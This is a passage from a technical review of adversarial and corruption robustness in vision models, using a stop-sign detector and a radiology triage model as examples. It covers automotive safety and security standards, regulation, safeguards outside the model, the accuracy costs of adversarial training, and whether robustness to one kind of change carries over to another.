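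2. List the conditions that could cause it, such as low sun, snow on the sign, a lorry in the way, an unfamiliar foreign design or a sign that has blown down.
3. If the risk is too high, change the function, for example by adding a map or lowering the approach speed.
4. Test the car in the known conditions and search for unknown ones, until the remaining risk is acceptable.

The resulting threat model consists of corruptions and distribution shifts, with priority given to those that matter most at junctions. It does not specify how robust the detector must be. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) criticised the earlier version for lacking strict criteria for robustness to unfamiliar data or attacks.

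### The same sign under ISO/SAE 21434

ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), covers attacks. It defines risk by impact (the size of the harm) and attack feasibility (how easily someone could carry out the attack). Neither measures how often attacks happen, so the risk level can't be used to estimate what share of stop signs will carry an adversarial patch.

Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023) describe the steps of a risk analysis in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*. The analyst identifies something worth protecting, such as the accuracy of the camera data, then the harm that would result from losing it and the attacks that could cause that loss. The analyst rates the impact of each harm from negligible to severe and the feasibility of each attack from very low to high. A table combines the two ratings into a risk level from 1 to 5.

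One way to rate feasibility is to add points for the effort an attack takes. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) gives the standard's example points for time, access and equipment. Points for expertise and inside knowledge are available from EVITA, an earlier scheme that Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium and 20 to 24 low. A plausible scoring of three routes to a missed stop sign looks like this:

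| Route | Time | Expertise | Inside knowledge | Access | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knock the sign over | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | High |
| Develop a patch over four months | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24 | Low |
| Make a patch in three weeks with a published tool | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | High |

When a threat has several routes, the analyst rates its feasibility by the most feasible one. The rating therefore stays high, however well the developer protects the detector against patches, until another measure addresses the fallen sign. This scoring rule follows the same reasoning as Gilmer and colleagues. In practice, an analyst might leave out the fallen sign because the camera data are still accurate when no sign is visible. The security assessment would then miss the most feasible route, and the team working on ISO 21448 would have to cover it.

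The scores are also unstable. A working published tool would move the patch from low feasibility to high, mainly because the points for time jump from 4 to 17 once an attack takes more than a month. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* reports similar swings for attacks on car electronics. The same route with major impact can have a risk level anywhere from 1 to 4, depending on the state of knowledge and the attacker's access. Low feasibility doesn't remove a threat from consideration, though, because a threat with the gravest impact still reaches level 3, according to *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025).

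Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, assessed both the safety and the security of a camera-based driving system. In the security assessment, they rated a sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road as high impact, medium feasibility and high overall risk. They gave the same ratings to an object unlike anything in the training data, so the ratings provide no reason to defend against one before the other. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they based the ratings on their own judgement, not on incident data.

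### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. It provides a model of how AI errors arise, a method for deriving safety requirements for the AI system, and guidance on data, testing and monitoring in use.

For example, a carmaker might accept one missed stop per million junctions. If a map catches 99% of the signs that the detector misses, the detector can miss one in 10,000, compared with one in a million without the map. The requirement on the vision model therefore depends on the safeguards around it. Engineers would then set limits for each distance and type of weather, and list the images that the training and test data must include. A developer who fixes a perturbation budget first skips this analysis.

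The document leaves hazard analysis to the other standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the document assumes somebody has already turned the vehicle's risk target into error rates for the AI component. That step is often the hardest, and the paper argues that existing standards don't achieve it for cars that drive themselves with a driver on standby.

### What regulators require

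UN Regulation 155 covers the cybersecurity of cars, vans, lorries and buses in places that apply it, including the EU and Japan but not the United States. A manufacturer must have an approved system for managing cybersecurity, assess the risks to each type of vehicle and show how it has reduced them. In the EU, the regulation has applied to all such new vehicles since July 2024. It deals with attackers, so other rules cover failures that involve no attacker, such as a detector failing in fog.

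The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that analyses scans. Its cybersecurity guidance recommends a threat model that covers the whole device and its connections. It also recommends rating threats by how easily someone could exploit them, because past incidents are a poor basis for estimating probabilities. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists inputs crafted to deceive a model as a threat. It also covers declining performance after release and recommends test data that represent the intended patients. FDA guidance isn't binding, but US law requires makers of internet-connected devices to plan for security flaws.

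Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the most explicit about attacks on models. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures against adversarial examples and poisoned training data. The article also covers unintended errors and faults, and mentions backup systems and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness.

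As adopted in 2024, the Act counts AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device, which would include most software that helps with diagnosis. Pavlitska and colleagues also list autonomous driving as a high-risk application. But Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars that need type approval under EU vehicle law. Instead, the Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

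These duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses the Act itself lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported the dates that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Neither these rules nor the published scopes of the ISO standards specify a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy. This is partly sensible, since no single number could suit both a sign reader and a tumour detector. But it allows a manufacturer to choose an easy budget, pass its own test and describe the product as robust. To challenge that choice, a regulator has to ask how the budget relates to a hazard.

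### Safeguards outside the model

A developer who starts from the hazard will often spend money outside the vision model, because one safeguard can deal with several causes. A stored map of stop signs helps when a sign has fallen over, is covered in snow, or has an adversarial patch on it. If the detector misses one sign in 100, the map lacks one in 100, and the two errors are independent, the car will miss only one sign in 10,000.

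The map and the detector may not be independent. A company that builds its map from its own cars' detections will tend to leave out the signs that are hard for its detector to recognise. Maps also go out of date, and temporary signs at roadworks may never appear on them. The car also needs a rule for when the map and the detector disagree. Stopping whenever either one reports a sign is safest at the junction, but each false report makes the car brake unnecessarily, which the driver behind may not expect.

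Redundant sensors help more with obstacles than with signs. Radar can detect an object at the roadside, but it can't read the lettering on a sign. Sensors can also fail together, as cameras and LiDAR often did in the *Agent-OBJ* simulations.

Plausibility checks reject outputs that make no physical sense, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air. They don't require a list of possible attacks, but they can't catch an error that looks reasonable, such as a missed stop sign at a junction, because a junction without one is plausible.

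Safe fallback means slowing down, stopping or handing control to a driver when the system is in trouble. The car first has to recognise the trouble, but Mohseni and colleagues point out that networks can be highly confident in wrong answers under attack or distribution shift. One method of estimating a steering network's uncertainty needed 128 passes through the network, which is a lot of computation for a car. A model can also decline to answer when it is unsure. This makes its remaining answers more accurate but triggers the fallback more often, and stopping in a busy lane is itself dangerous.

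A manufacturer can also limit where and when the system works, for instance to mapped streets in good weather. This may be the surest way to avoid difficult conditions, but it makes the product less useful. It does little against an attacker, who can attack on a mapped street in good weather. Enforcing the limit may also depend on AI. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) uses a module that detects the boundary of the permitted area as an example of a component that needs its own AI safety requirements.

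In radiology, the counterpart of a missed stop sign might be a model putting an X-ray of a collapsed lung at the bottom of the reading list. A hospital could require a radiologist to open every chest X-ray within an hour, whatever its score. This rule would limit the delay whether the cause was a poor image, an unfamiliar scanner or tampering. But it would take staff time, and an hour may be too long for the sickest patients. The radiologist also wouldn't always detect tampering, because people can't see a faint perturbation, and radiologists missed many of the fakes in the mammogram study.

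## How much accuracy each intervention costs

Adding a second sensor or a stored map doesn't change the vision model's accuracy, but many interventions inside the model reduce it. On traffic signs, defences have reduced clean accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 22 points. Most research on these losses concerns adversarial training, where they have been large and hard to remove.

### Why resisting attacks can cost accuracy

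Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that the cost can be unavoidable, using an artificial problem simple enough to work through by hand. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model has to guess it from $d+1$ numbers. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) writes them as

$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}$$

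With $p=0.95$, $\alpha=3$ and $d=10{,}000$, the feature $x_0$ is right 95% of the time. Each of the other features follows a bell curve shifted by only 0.03 towards the correct answer, so alone it is right about 51% of the time. But the sum of these other features, divided by $\sqrt{d}$, has a mean of $3y$ and a standard deviation of 1, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time.

If an attacker can change every number by up to 0.06, twice the size of the shift, each weak feature can be made to favor the wrong answer as strongly as it favored the right one. The sum is then right only 0.13% of the time. The attacker can't change the sign of $x_0$, which would have to move by more than 1. The weak features are called nonrobust features because they help prediction but a tiny, chosen perturbation can reverse them. A classifier that has to withstand this attacker must rely on $x_0$, so its accuracy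 is 95%, almost 5 points lower than it could otherwise reach.

Compromising between clean and robust accuracy doesn't work well either. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) restates the theorem as a limit: a classifier with clean error of at most $\gamma$ has robust accuracy of at most $\gamma\,p/(1-p)$, which is $19\gamma$ here. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 97% clean accuracy can have at most 57%.

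More data wouldn't help, because the argument holds even for a classifier that knows the distribution exactly. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) similarly concludes that adversarial training can lower clean accuracy, even with unlimited data, in simplified transformers that learn a new classification task from examples in their input.

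How much accuracy is lost depends heavily on the assumptions. If the attacker can move each weak feature by only half its shift, a classifier that weighs all the features sensibly gets 99.9% on clean inputs and 97.9% under attack, so robustness requires giving up hardly any accuracy. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks* shows that the trade-off also improves when the attacker can't reach some of the features. If half of the weak features were out of reach, a classifier could use those together with $x_0$ and be right 99.4% of the time, attacked or not. If $x_0$ were right 99.9% of the time, there would be no trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

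The theorem shows that a loss of accuracy is possible, but not whether photographs resemble the toy problem. People still recognise most photographs after a small perturbation, so images must contain reliable features that such a perturbation can't easily reverse. This is the main reason to suspect that much of the accuracy lost in practice is due to limited data and poor training methods.

### How much of the cost is avoidable

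*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, the paper behind TRADES, splits a model's errors under attack into natural error, on images the model gets wrong even without an attack, and boundary error, on images it gets right until someone perturbs them. In Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the standard model had a natural error of 5.6% and a boundary error of 93.1%. Adversarial training reduced boundary error by 56 points, to 37.3%, but raised natural error by 10 points, to 15.6%. Researchers disagree about how much of that 10-point increase a better method could avoid.

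In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) improved clean accuracy, with little effect on final robustness, by weakening the perturbations on some training images. These were images that the model classified correctly but that an attack could make it misclassify with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. They attribute this to full-strength perturbations on such images complicating the boundary between classes without teaching the model anything it can use on new images. They also proved, for a problem with two bell-shaped classes, that extra unlabelled data can close the gap between clean and robust error, the opposite of what happens in the toy problem above.

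The method's practical gains are small, though. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a small network, it raised clean accuracy from 82.9% to 83.7% and robust accuracy from 46.7% to 47.9%, compared with ordinary adversarial training. A standard ResNet-18 gets about 93% clean accuracy, so the method still falls about nine points short.

Changes to the training recipe have sometimes improved both clean and robust accuracy. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), a revised procedure raised the clean accuracy of one ImageNet transformer from 62.3% to 69.1% and its robust accuracy from 28.8% to 34.6%, with the same network and the same perturbation budget of 4/255. A second network, Swin-B, started out much better and gained only about one point on clean images and less than one under attack. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) also found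 that minor changes significantly affected robustness, especially using a few convolutions in place of the layer that first cuts the image into patches. A badly tuned recipe can therefore make adversarial training appear to reduce accuracy more than it has to.

Even with a good recipe, adversarial training at the usual budgets lowers clean accuracy considerably. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports drops of about 10 points for its three networks, which had clean accuracies of 80.4%, 81.7% and 82.7% with standard training. At a much smaller budget of 0.5/255, *RobustART* (2021) found that adversarial training raised the clean accuracy of transformers but lowered that of convolutional networks. This fits the toy problem, where defending against a weak enough attacker barely reduces accuracy, but a model trained against changes of half a brightness level offers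 little protection.

### 186 robust models against their standard counterparts

Papers on new defences usually report a robust model's clean and robust accuracy, but not what a standard model would have scored. *VanillaBench*, which Niklas Bunzel of the Fraunhofer SIT research institute compiled in July 2026, adds the standard model's score for 186 adversarially trained models listed on RobustBench. The models fall into four settings, each with its own dataset and budget. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes instead of ten.

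The last four columns show how many points of clean accuracy the average robust model loses against different baselines.

| Setting | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Best standard model | Median standard model | Same or related architecture | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
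| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The choice of baseline can double the apparent accuracy loss, and the right baseline depends on the decision. For a developer considering adversarially retraining an existing network, the relevant figure is the same-architecture loss, which is 8.5 points on ImageNet. A buyer who could install any finished model gives up more, because the best standard ImageNet model in the comparison scores 91.0% and the median one 82.6%. But some of the gap to the best model reflects its size and training data, and would exist without any defence. *VanillaBench* also compares each robust model with the best standard model published by the same year, which makes almost no difference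 because the leading standard models came out early.

The architecture-matched figures are also flawed, because 94 of the 184 matches use a related architecture when no standard accuracy had been published for the exact one. In the CIFAR-10 $\ell_2$ setting, for instance, the most robust model appears to be 0.17 points more accurate than its standard counterpart. But the robust model is a WideResNet-70-16 and the counterpart is a much smaller WideResNet-40-8, so the comparison probably understates the loss of accuracy.

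On CIFAR-100 the error seems to go in the opposite direction, overstating the loss. *VanillaBench* reports an accuracy loss of 20.21 points for the most robust model, which has a clean accuracy of 75.13%. That implies a standard accuracy of 95.34%, but a standard WideResNet-28-10 gets only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The paper uses exactly 95.34% as the baseline for the same architecture on CIFAR-10, so it apparently used a CIFAR-10 figure in the CIFAR-100 comparison. The headline range of 3.5 to 17.5 points is therefore less reliable than the range of 4.0 to 14.0 points for exact matches, although the 4.0 figure is based on only nine models and the 14.0 figure on ten.

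The ImageNet result is the most useful of the four because all 30 matches are exact. Individual matches range from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4. The average includes older robust models, which tend to be less accurate. Those from 2019 had a mean clean accuracy of 62.6%, compared with 77.4% for those from 2024. Including them would make the average loss an overestimate for a developer starting today. Older baselines would have the opposite effect, since many are standard networks trained with their original recipes, and newer recipes make some of the same networks more accurate.

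The accuracy lost to adversarial training depends heavily on the perturbation budget, as well as on the dataset and network. Changing every colour value of a CIFAR image by 8/255 amounts to an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.7, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. On CIFAR-10, training with the smaller budget reduced accuracy by roughly half as much.

### The best ImageNet models so far

AdvXL, from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), appears to have the highest published combination of clean and robust accuracy on ImageNet. Its largest model, with about a billion parameters, correctly classifies 83.9% of clean images and 71.0% under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255. It therefore misclassifies about 16 of every 100 images without an attack and about 29 under attack.

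The most robust ImageNet model in *VanillaBench*, which does not include AdvXL, has 78.8% clean and 62.1% robust accuracy. As far as published results show, no newer model has overtaken AdvXL. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, from November 2026, uses four high-performing robust models, the best of which gets 79.7% on clean images and 62.3% under AutoAttack on a sample of 1,000 images.

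AdvXL's clean accuracy of 83.9% is higher than that of the median standard model in *VanillaBench* and 7 points lower than that of the best one. AdvXL had far more training data than most of the models it beats, so this result doesn't show that robustness comes without a loss of accuracy. A fair test would be to train the same network on the same billion images without attacks.

### What more data and larger models change

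Wang and colleagues achieved this with a larger network, more data and longer training. All the networks in this table are vision transformers. Robust accuracy means accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, which is somewhat weaker than AutoAttack.

| Network | Training images | Relative computing | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 1 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
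| Huge | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 11 | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| Huge | With 13 million more | 16 | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| Huge | With 1.3 billion more | 77 | 83.3 | 68.2 |

Clean and robust accuracy rose together at every step, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that improving one must always reduce the other. Using a larger network improved robustness little without more data. Moving from the second-largest network to the largest in this comparison raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points with ImageNet alone and by 2.2 points with the larger dataset.

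Standard models also improve with scale, so rising accuracy in robust models doesn't mean that the accuracy gap has closed. In *VanillaBench*, the average robust ImageNet model from 2019 was 25 points behind the best standard model of its time, and the average one from 2024 was 14 points behind. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), larger networks made adversarially trained models more accurate, but they remained significantly less accurate than the best standard models. The best standard results came from fairly small networks, which suggests that a network needs more capacity to be robust than to be accurate.

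Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict where this growth ends. They trained hundreds of CIFAR-10 models and fitted the loss under attack with a formula of the form

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{M^{b}}+E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $M$ the number of training images and $E$ the loss that remains however large both become. $B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the training images, most of which were synthetic. Their best model had 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy, but the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Getting there would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs available at the time.

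Part of this limit seems to come from the test itself. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best model. Assuming people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, average human accuracy would also be about 90%. The three judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly matched their labels. In some, the attack had turned the object into a recognisable example of another class. The panel was small, but the images support the earlier objection that norms are a poor measure of whether an image's meaning has changed. Bartoldson and colleagues found early signs that attacks used in training create such images too. Learning the old labels for them might well make a model less accurate on clean images, a loss caused by the perturbation budget rather than by robustness itself.

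Scaling up data and model size without adversarial training helps against image alterations that require no knowledge of the model. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on such alterations, including coloured masks, corruptions and changes of style. Their success rate fell by about 3 points for each tenfold increase in training data and 13 points for each tenfold increase in model size. The two effects are hard to separate because the larger models also tended to have more data. Curation mattered too, since some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far larger collections from the web.

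Increasing a model's size alone does not protect it against white-box attacks, which use small perturbations computed for that specific model. In *Dithering Defense* (2026), attacks reduced an image-retrieval score to below 1.6% for all three sizes of an undefended vision model. A developer who installs a large pretrained model can therefore expect it to be more robust to altered images in general, but not to white-box attacks.

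A defence may still reduce accuracy less in larger models. The defence in the same paper is dithering, which stores each pixel at one of a few brightness levels and spreads the rounding error over neighbouring pixels. With three levels, it lowered the retrieval score on clean images by 7.3 points for the small model and 0.3 points for the large one. With four levels, the large model's clean score rose by 1.2 points. These results are attractive, but rounding pixel values is one of the steps that masked gradients in earlier defences, so how convincing the protection is depends on the attacks that researchers have tried on it.

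### Computing costs

Adversarial training also takes much more compute than standard training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the usual ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much compute, and Wang and colleagues cite a range of 3 to 30 times for the whole process. More data and larger networks multiply the compute further. The best model for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, took more than $10^{21}$ operations to train.

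AdvXL reduced computing by training mostly on small images with weak attacks, then briefly on full-size images with stronger attacks. In a test on the base network, pretraining on images of half the width and height cut computing by three quarters, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and robust accuracy by 2 points. The largest model still used about 12 times as much computing as the previous record holder, though Wang and colleagues estimate that it would have needed 250 times as much without these savings.

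Few hospitals or makers of medical software could afford this, but one company could train a robust model and license it to many others. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers* offers some theoretical support for this approach, since its simplified models stay robust on new tasks without further adversarial training. That result may not hold for a real network adapted to chest X-rays.

The compute needed to run a model can matter more than the compute needed to train it, because a fleet runs the model on every frame. An adversarially trained network runs as fast as a standard one of the same size, but the most robust ones tend to be large. AdvXL's biggest model has about five times as many parameters as the most robust ImageNet model in *VanillaBench*. Developers can shift some of this compute to training by using a smaller model. With the same training compute, Bartoldson and colleagues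 built a CIFAR-10 model with 79 million parameters that was about a point more robust than an earlier one with 267 million. Halving a model's size from the most efficient size would require only about 10% more training to reach the same loss.

Defences that classify each image many times are much slower. At 30 frames a second, randomised smoothing with even 100 noisy copies of each image would require 3,000 classifications a second for each camera. The masking defence for traffic signs needs less computation. Its 666 masks and mask pairs correspond to 36 single masks, so trying each single mask once takes at least 36 classifications per sign. That may be feasible for a small image of one sign, but it would be a heavy load for a detector that processes the whole camera frame.

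### Costs side by side

This table combines these results with those from earlier sections. It is not a ranking, since a method that reduces accuracy only slightly under one threat model may give no protection under another. The scores also come from different tasks, and a point of recall on everyday photographs is not equivalent to a point of accuracy on road signs.

| Intervention | Change in clean accuracy, in points | Measured on | Threat model | Extra computing |
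|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, mean of 30 models | −8.5 | ImageNet | Attack, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | Training 3 to 30 times as expensive |
| Adversarial training, mean of 41 exact matches | −7.9 | CIFAR-10 | Attack, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | As above |
| Adversarial training, mean of 9 exact matches | −4.0 | CIFAR-10 | Attack, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | As above |
| Adversarial training of a detector | −1.2 (recall) | COCO | Patch on a stop sign | More training |
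| Training and predicting with masks | −5.5 | Traffic signs | Patch on 2.4% of the image | At least 36 classifications per sign |
| Fewer brightness levels | −0.05 | Traffic signs, small network | Attacks on sign images | Very little |
| Random resizing and padding | −22 on a small network, −3 on a larger one | Traffic signs | Attacks on sign images | Very little |
| Dithering with three levels | −7.3 on a small model, −0.3 on a large one (retrieval score) | Photographs of landmarks | Attacks with small perturbations | Very little |
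| Training on the worst random perturbations | −0.6 | CIFAR-10 | Random changes up to 8/255 | More training |
| Training on Gaussian noise | −0.2 | ImageNet | 15 corruptions | Fine-tuning |
| Learned noise and stylised images | −2.0 | ImageNet | 15 corruptions | More training and a second network |
| AugMix | +1.5, perhaps partly from longer training | ImageNet | 15 corruptions | Twice the usual passes through the data |

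## Whether robustness to one kind of change carries over to another

The accuracy lost to adversarial training would be easier to accept if it also helped a car in fog or a tumour detector at a new hospital. In some experiments, adversarial training appears to improve accuracy on corrupted images, but in others accuracy in fog falls sharply. Much of the conflict arises because the studies used different perturbation budgets, methods of averaging over corruptions and file formats for their test images.

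### Errors in noise and errors under attack

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue that attacks and random noise expose the same weakness. Think of every possible image as a point in space, with a boundary between the images a model gets right and those it gets wrong. For a linear model this boundary is flat. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ causes an error with probability $\mu$, the nearest error is then at an $\ell_2$ distance of

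$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the function used in randomised smoothing. Suppose noise with $\sigma=0.1$, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, causes an error 1% of the time. $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, which puts a typical noisy copy at a distance of $0.1\times\sqrt{3072}$, or about 5.5. An attacker can therefore cause an error with a change less than a twentieth the size of random noise that is harmless 99% of the time. Cutting the error rate in noise to one in a million would only double the attacker's distance, to 0.48.

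The formula describes neural networks fairly well, even though they aren't linear. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, Ford and colleagues compared the noise level that caused a 1% error rate with the distance to the nearest error a PGD attack could find. Most images were close to the predicted line. The researchers also cite a theorem that holds for a boundary of any shape. If noise causes errors at a rate $\mu$ below one half, at least half of the noisy copies are within distance $d$ of an error. A model therefore can't withstand attacks on noisy images unless it makes very few errors in noise alone.

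Developers can check a new defence with little computation by testing whether it improves accuracy in Gaussian noise. The failed defences that Ford and colleagues examined, which had masked their gradients, did not improve it.

A model can resist attacks without handling noise well. The adversarially trained digit model from Madry's group had learned to round each pixel to black or white, which cancels small changes. It correctly classified 78% of images with Gaussian noise, compared with 97% for a standard model. Training on noise gives only modest protection against attacks. Rusak and colleagues tested ResNet-50 networks against an attacker who could change each pixel value by about a quarter of a brightness level. Noise training raised accuracy from 18% to 28%, while adversarial training raised it to 59%.

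The argument also covers only noise. The 2020 review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* accepts that resisting small $\ell_2$ attacks provably helps with random noise, but warns that the distances researchers use to limit attacks are a poor match for most natural changes.

### Why studies of adversarial training disagree

The effect of adversarial training on robustness to common corruptions depends on the perturbation budget. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks with a range of $\ell_\infty$ budgets and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the ImageNet-C corruptions to CIFAR-10. Compared with 74.5% accuracy for the standard model, adversarial training raised accuracy to 82.7% with a budget of 1/255 but lowered it to 73.8% with the usual budget of 8/255. Larger budgets reduce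 accuracy on clean images, and a model that gets more clean images wrong tends to get more corrupted ones wrong too.

The gain almost disappeared on larger photographs. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 of ImageNet's classes, the best $\ell_\infty$ budget raised accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5% to 47.7%, and the best $\ell_2$ budget raised it to 48.4%. On CIFAR-10, adding Gaussian noise to half of the training images gave 85.0% accuracy on corrupted images, better than adversarial training, though the test includes similar noise. Adding it to every image gave only 80.5%, because the model overfitted to one strength of noise.

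Rusak and colleagues tested existing adversarially trained models, without adjusting their budgets for corruptions, and found large losses in accuracy on ImageNet-C. A standard ResNet-50 scored 39.2%, compared with 29.1% for an adversarially trained one. Its clean accuracy was 60.5%, about 15 points below the standard model's. On corrupted images, the standard model kept 52% of its clean accuracy and the adversarially trained one kept 48%, so lower clean accuracy accounts for most of the average loss.

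Adversarial training cut a ResNet-152's accuracy from 49.1% to 4.6% in fog and from 42.8% to 9.3% at altered contrast. The same model improved slightly on snow, from 38.7% to 42.0%, and on pixelated images, from 50.5% to 54.1%. A carmaker who looked only at average accuracy across corruptions would miss the almost complete failure in simulated fog. Training with small perturbation budgets did not solve this problem. On CIFAR-10, every method that Kireev and colleagues compared with standard training was less accurate on the fog and contrast corruptions.

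Even the file format of the test images can change the result. One of Ford and colleagues' noise-trained ImageNet models got 57% of images right under the most severe Gaussian noise when software added the noise directly, but only 10% on ImageNet-C's published files, which JPEG compression had altered slightly. In the most severe fog, noise training appeared to lower accuracy by 11 points when software added the fog directly and by less than 3 on the published files, so two careful studies could easily disagree about this effect because of file format alone.

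### Broad patterns and fine detail

Any image can be broken down into wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad, gradual changes, such as a sky that darkens towards the top, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. Fog and changes in contrast mainly alter the low frequencies, while blur removes fine detail. Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies, so random noise, which is spread evenly over all frequencies, affects fine detail more.

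*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) uses this to explain the conflicting results. It proposes that noise training and adversarial training make a network rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns. This helps when a corruption spoils the detail and hurts when it spoils the broad patterns. The paper's results on CIFAR-10 fit the explanation. The figures are percentages correct, except for mCE, which here divides each model's errors by those of the standard model, so lower is better.

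| Model | Clean | Shot noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast | All corruptions | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96 | 68 | 57 | 90 | 82 | 77 | 100 |
| Gaussian noise | 94 | 92 | 80 | 72 | 57 | 83 | 98 |
| Adversarial training | 87 | 83 | 80 | 73 | 77 | 81 | 108 |
| Filter that removes fine detail | 92 | 74 | 88 | 82 | 69 | 83 | 89 |
| AutoAugment | 97 | 78 | 76 | 95 | 95 | 86 | 64 |

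The filter removes fine detail from each image before the network receives it. It is a useful check because it involves no noise or attacks during training, and it produces the same pattern of gains and losses. In another test, the researchers added noise made only of the lowest frequencies, and the standard model had less than half the error rate of the noise-trained and adversarially trained models.

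The choice of score can also reverse a conclusion. In the table, adversarial training raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 77% to 81%, yet its mCE was worse than the standard model's. The error rate on brightened images, for instance, rose from 5% to 13%, which lowers accuracy by only 8 points but counts as 2.6 times the error in mCE.

Frequency doesn't fully explain when robustness carries over. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency content as fog, and its accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suspect that a network can ignore fine detail but not broad patterns, because broad patterns carry most of the information that identifies an object. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) also treats robustness to fog and contrast changes as harder to obtain than robustness to noise.

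AutoAugment, a varied set of image operations that an automated search chose to improve clean accuracy, worked better. Even without its brightness and contrast operations, which resemble corruptions in the test, it improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation. For a car that has to drive in fog, this kind of training looks much safer than adversarial training.

However, a filter that removes fine detail does not defend against attackers. The standard model was sensitive to added waves at nearly all frequencies, so an attacker who can't use fine detail can look for broader patterns that cause errors.

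### When attack training favours the background

Corruptions leave the scene unchanged, but a new place may change how objects relate to their surroundings. Taori and colleagues found no correlation between robustness to attacks and effective robustness on new photographs. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) give a reason why adversarial training might harm robustness on such photographs. They distinguish core features, which determine the correct answer, from spurious features, which merely accompany it in the training data. A background is often spurious, as is a hospital's metal marker on an X-ray.

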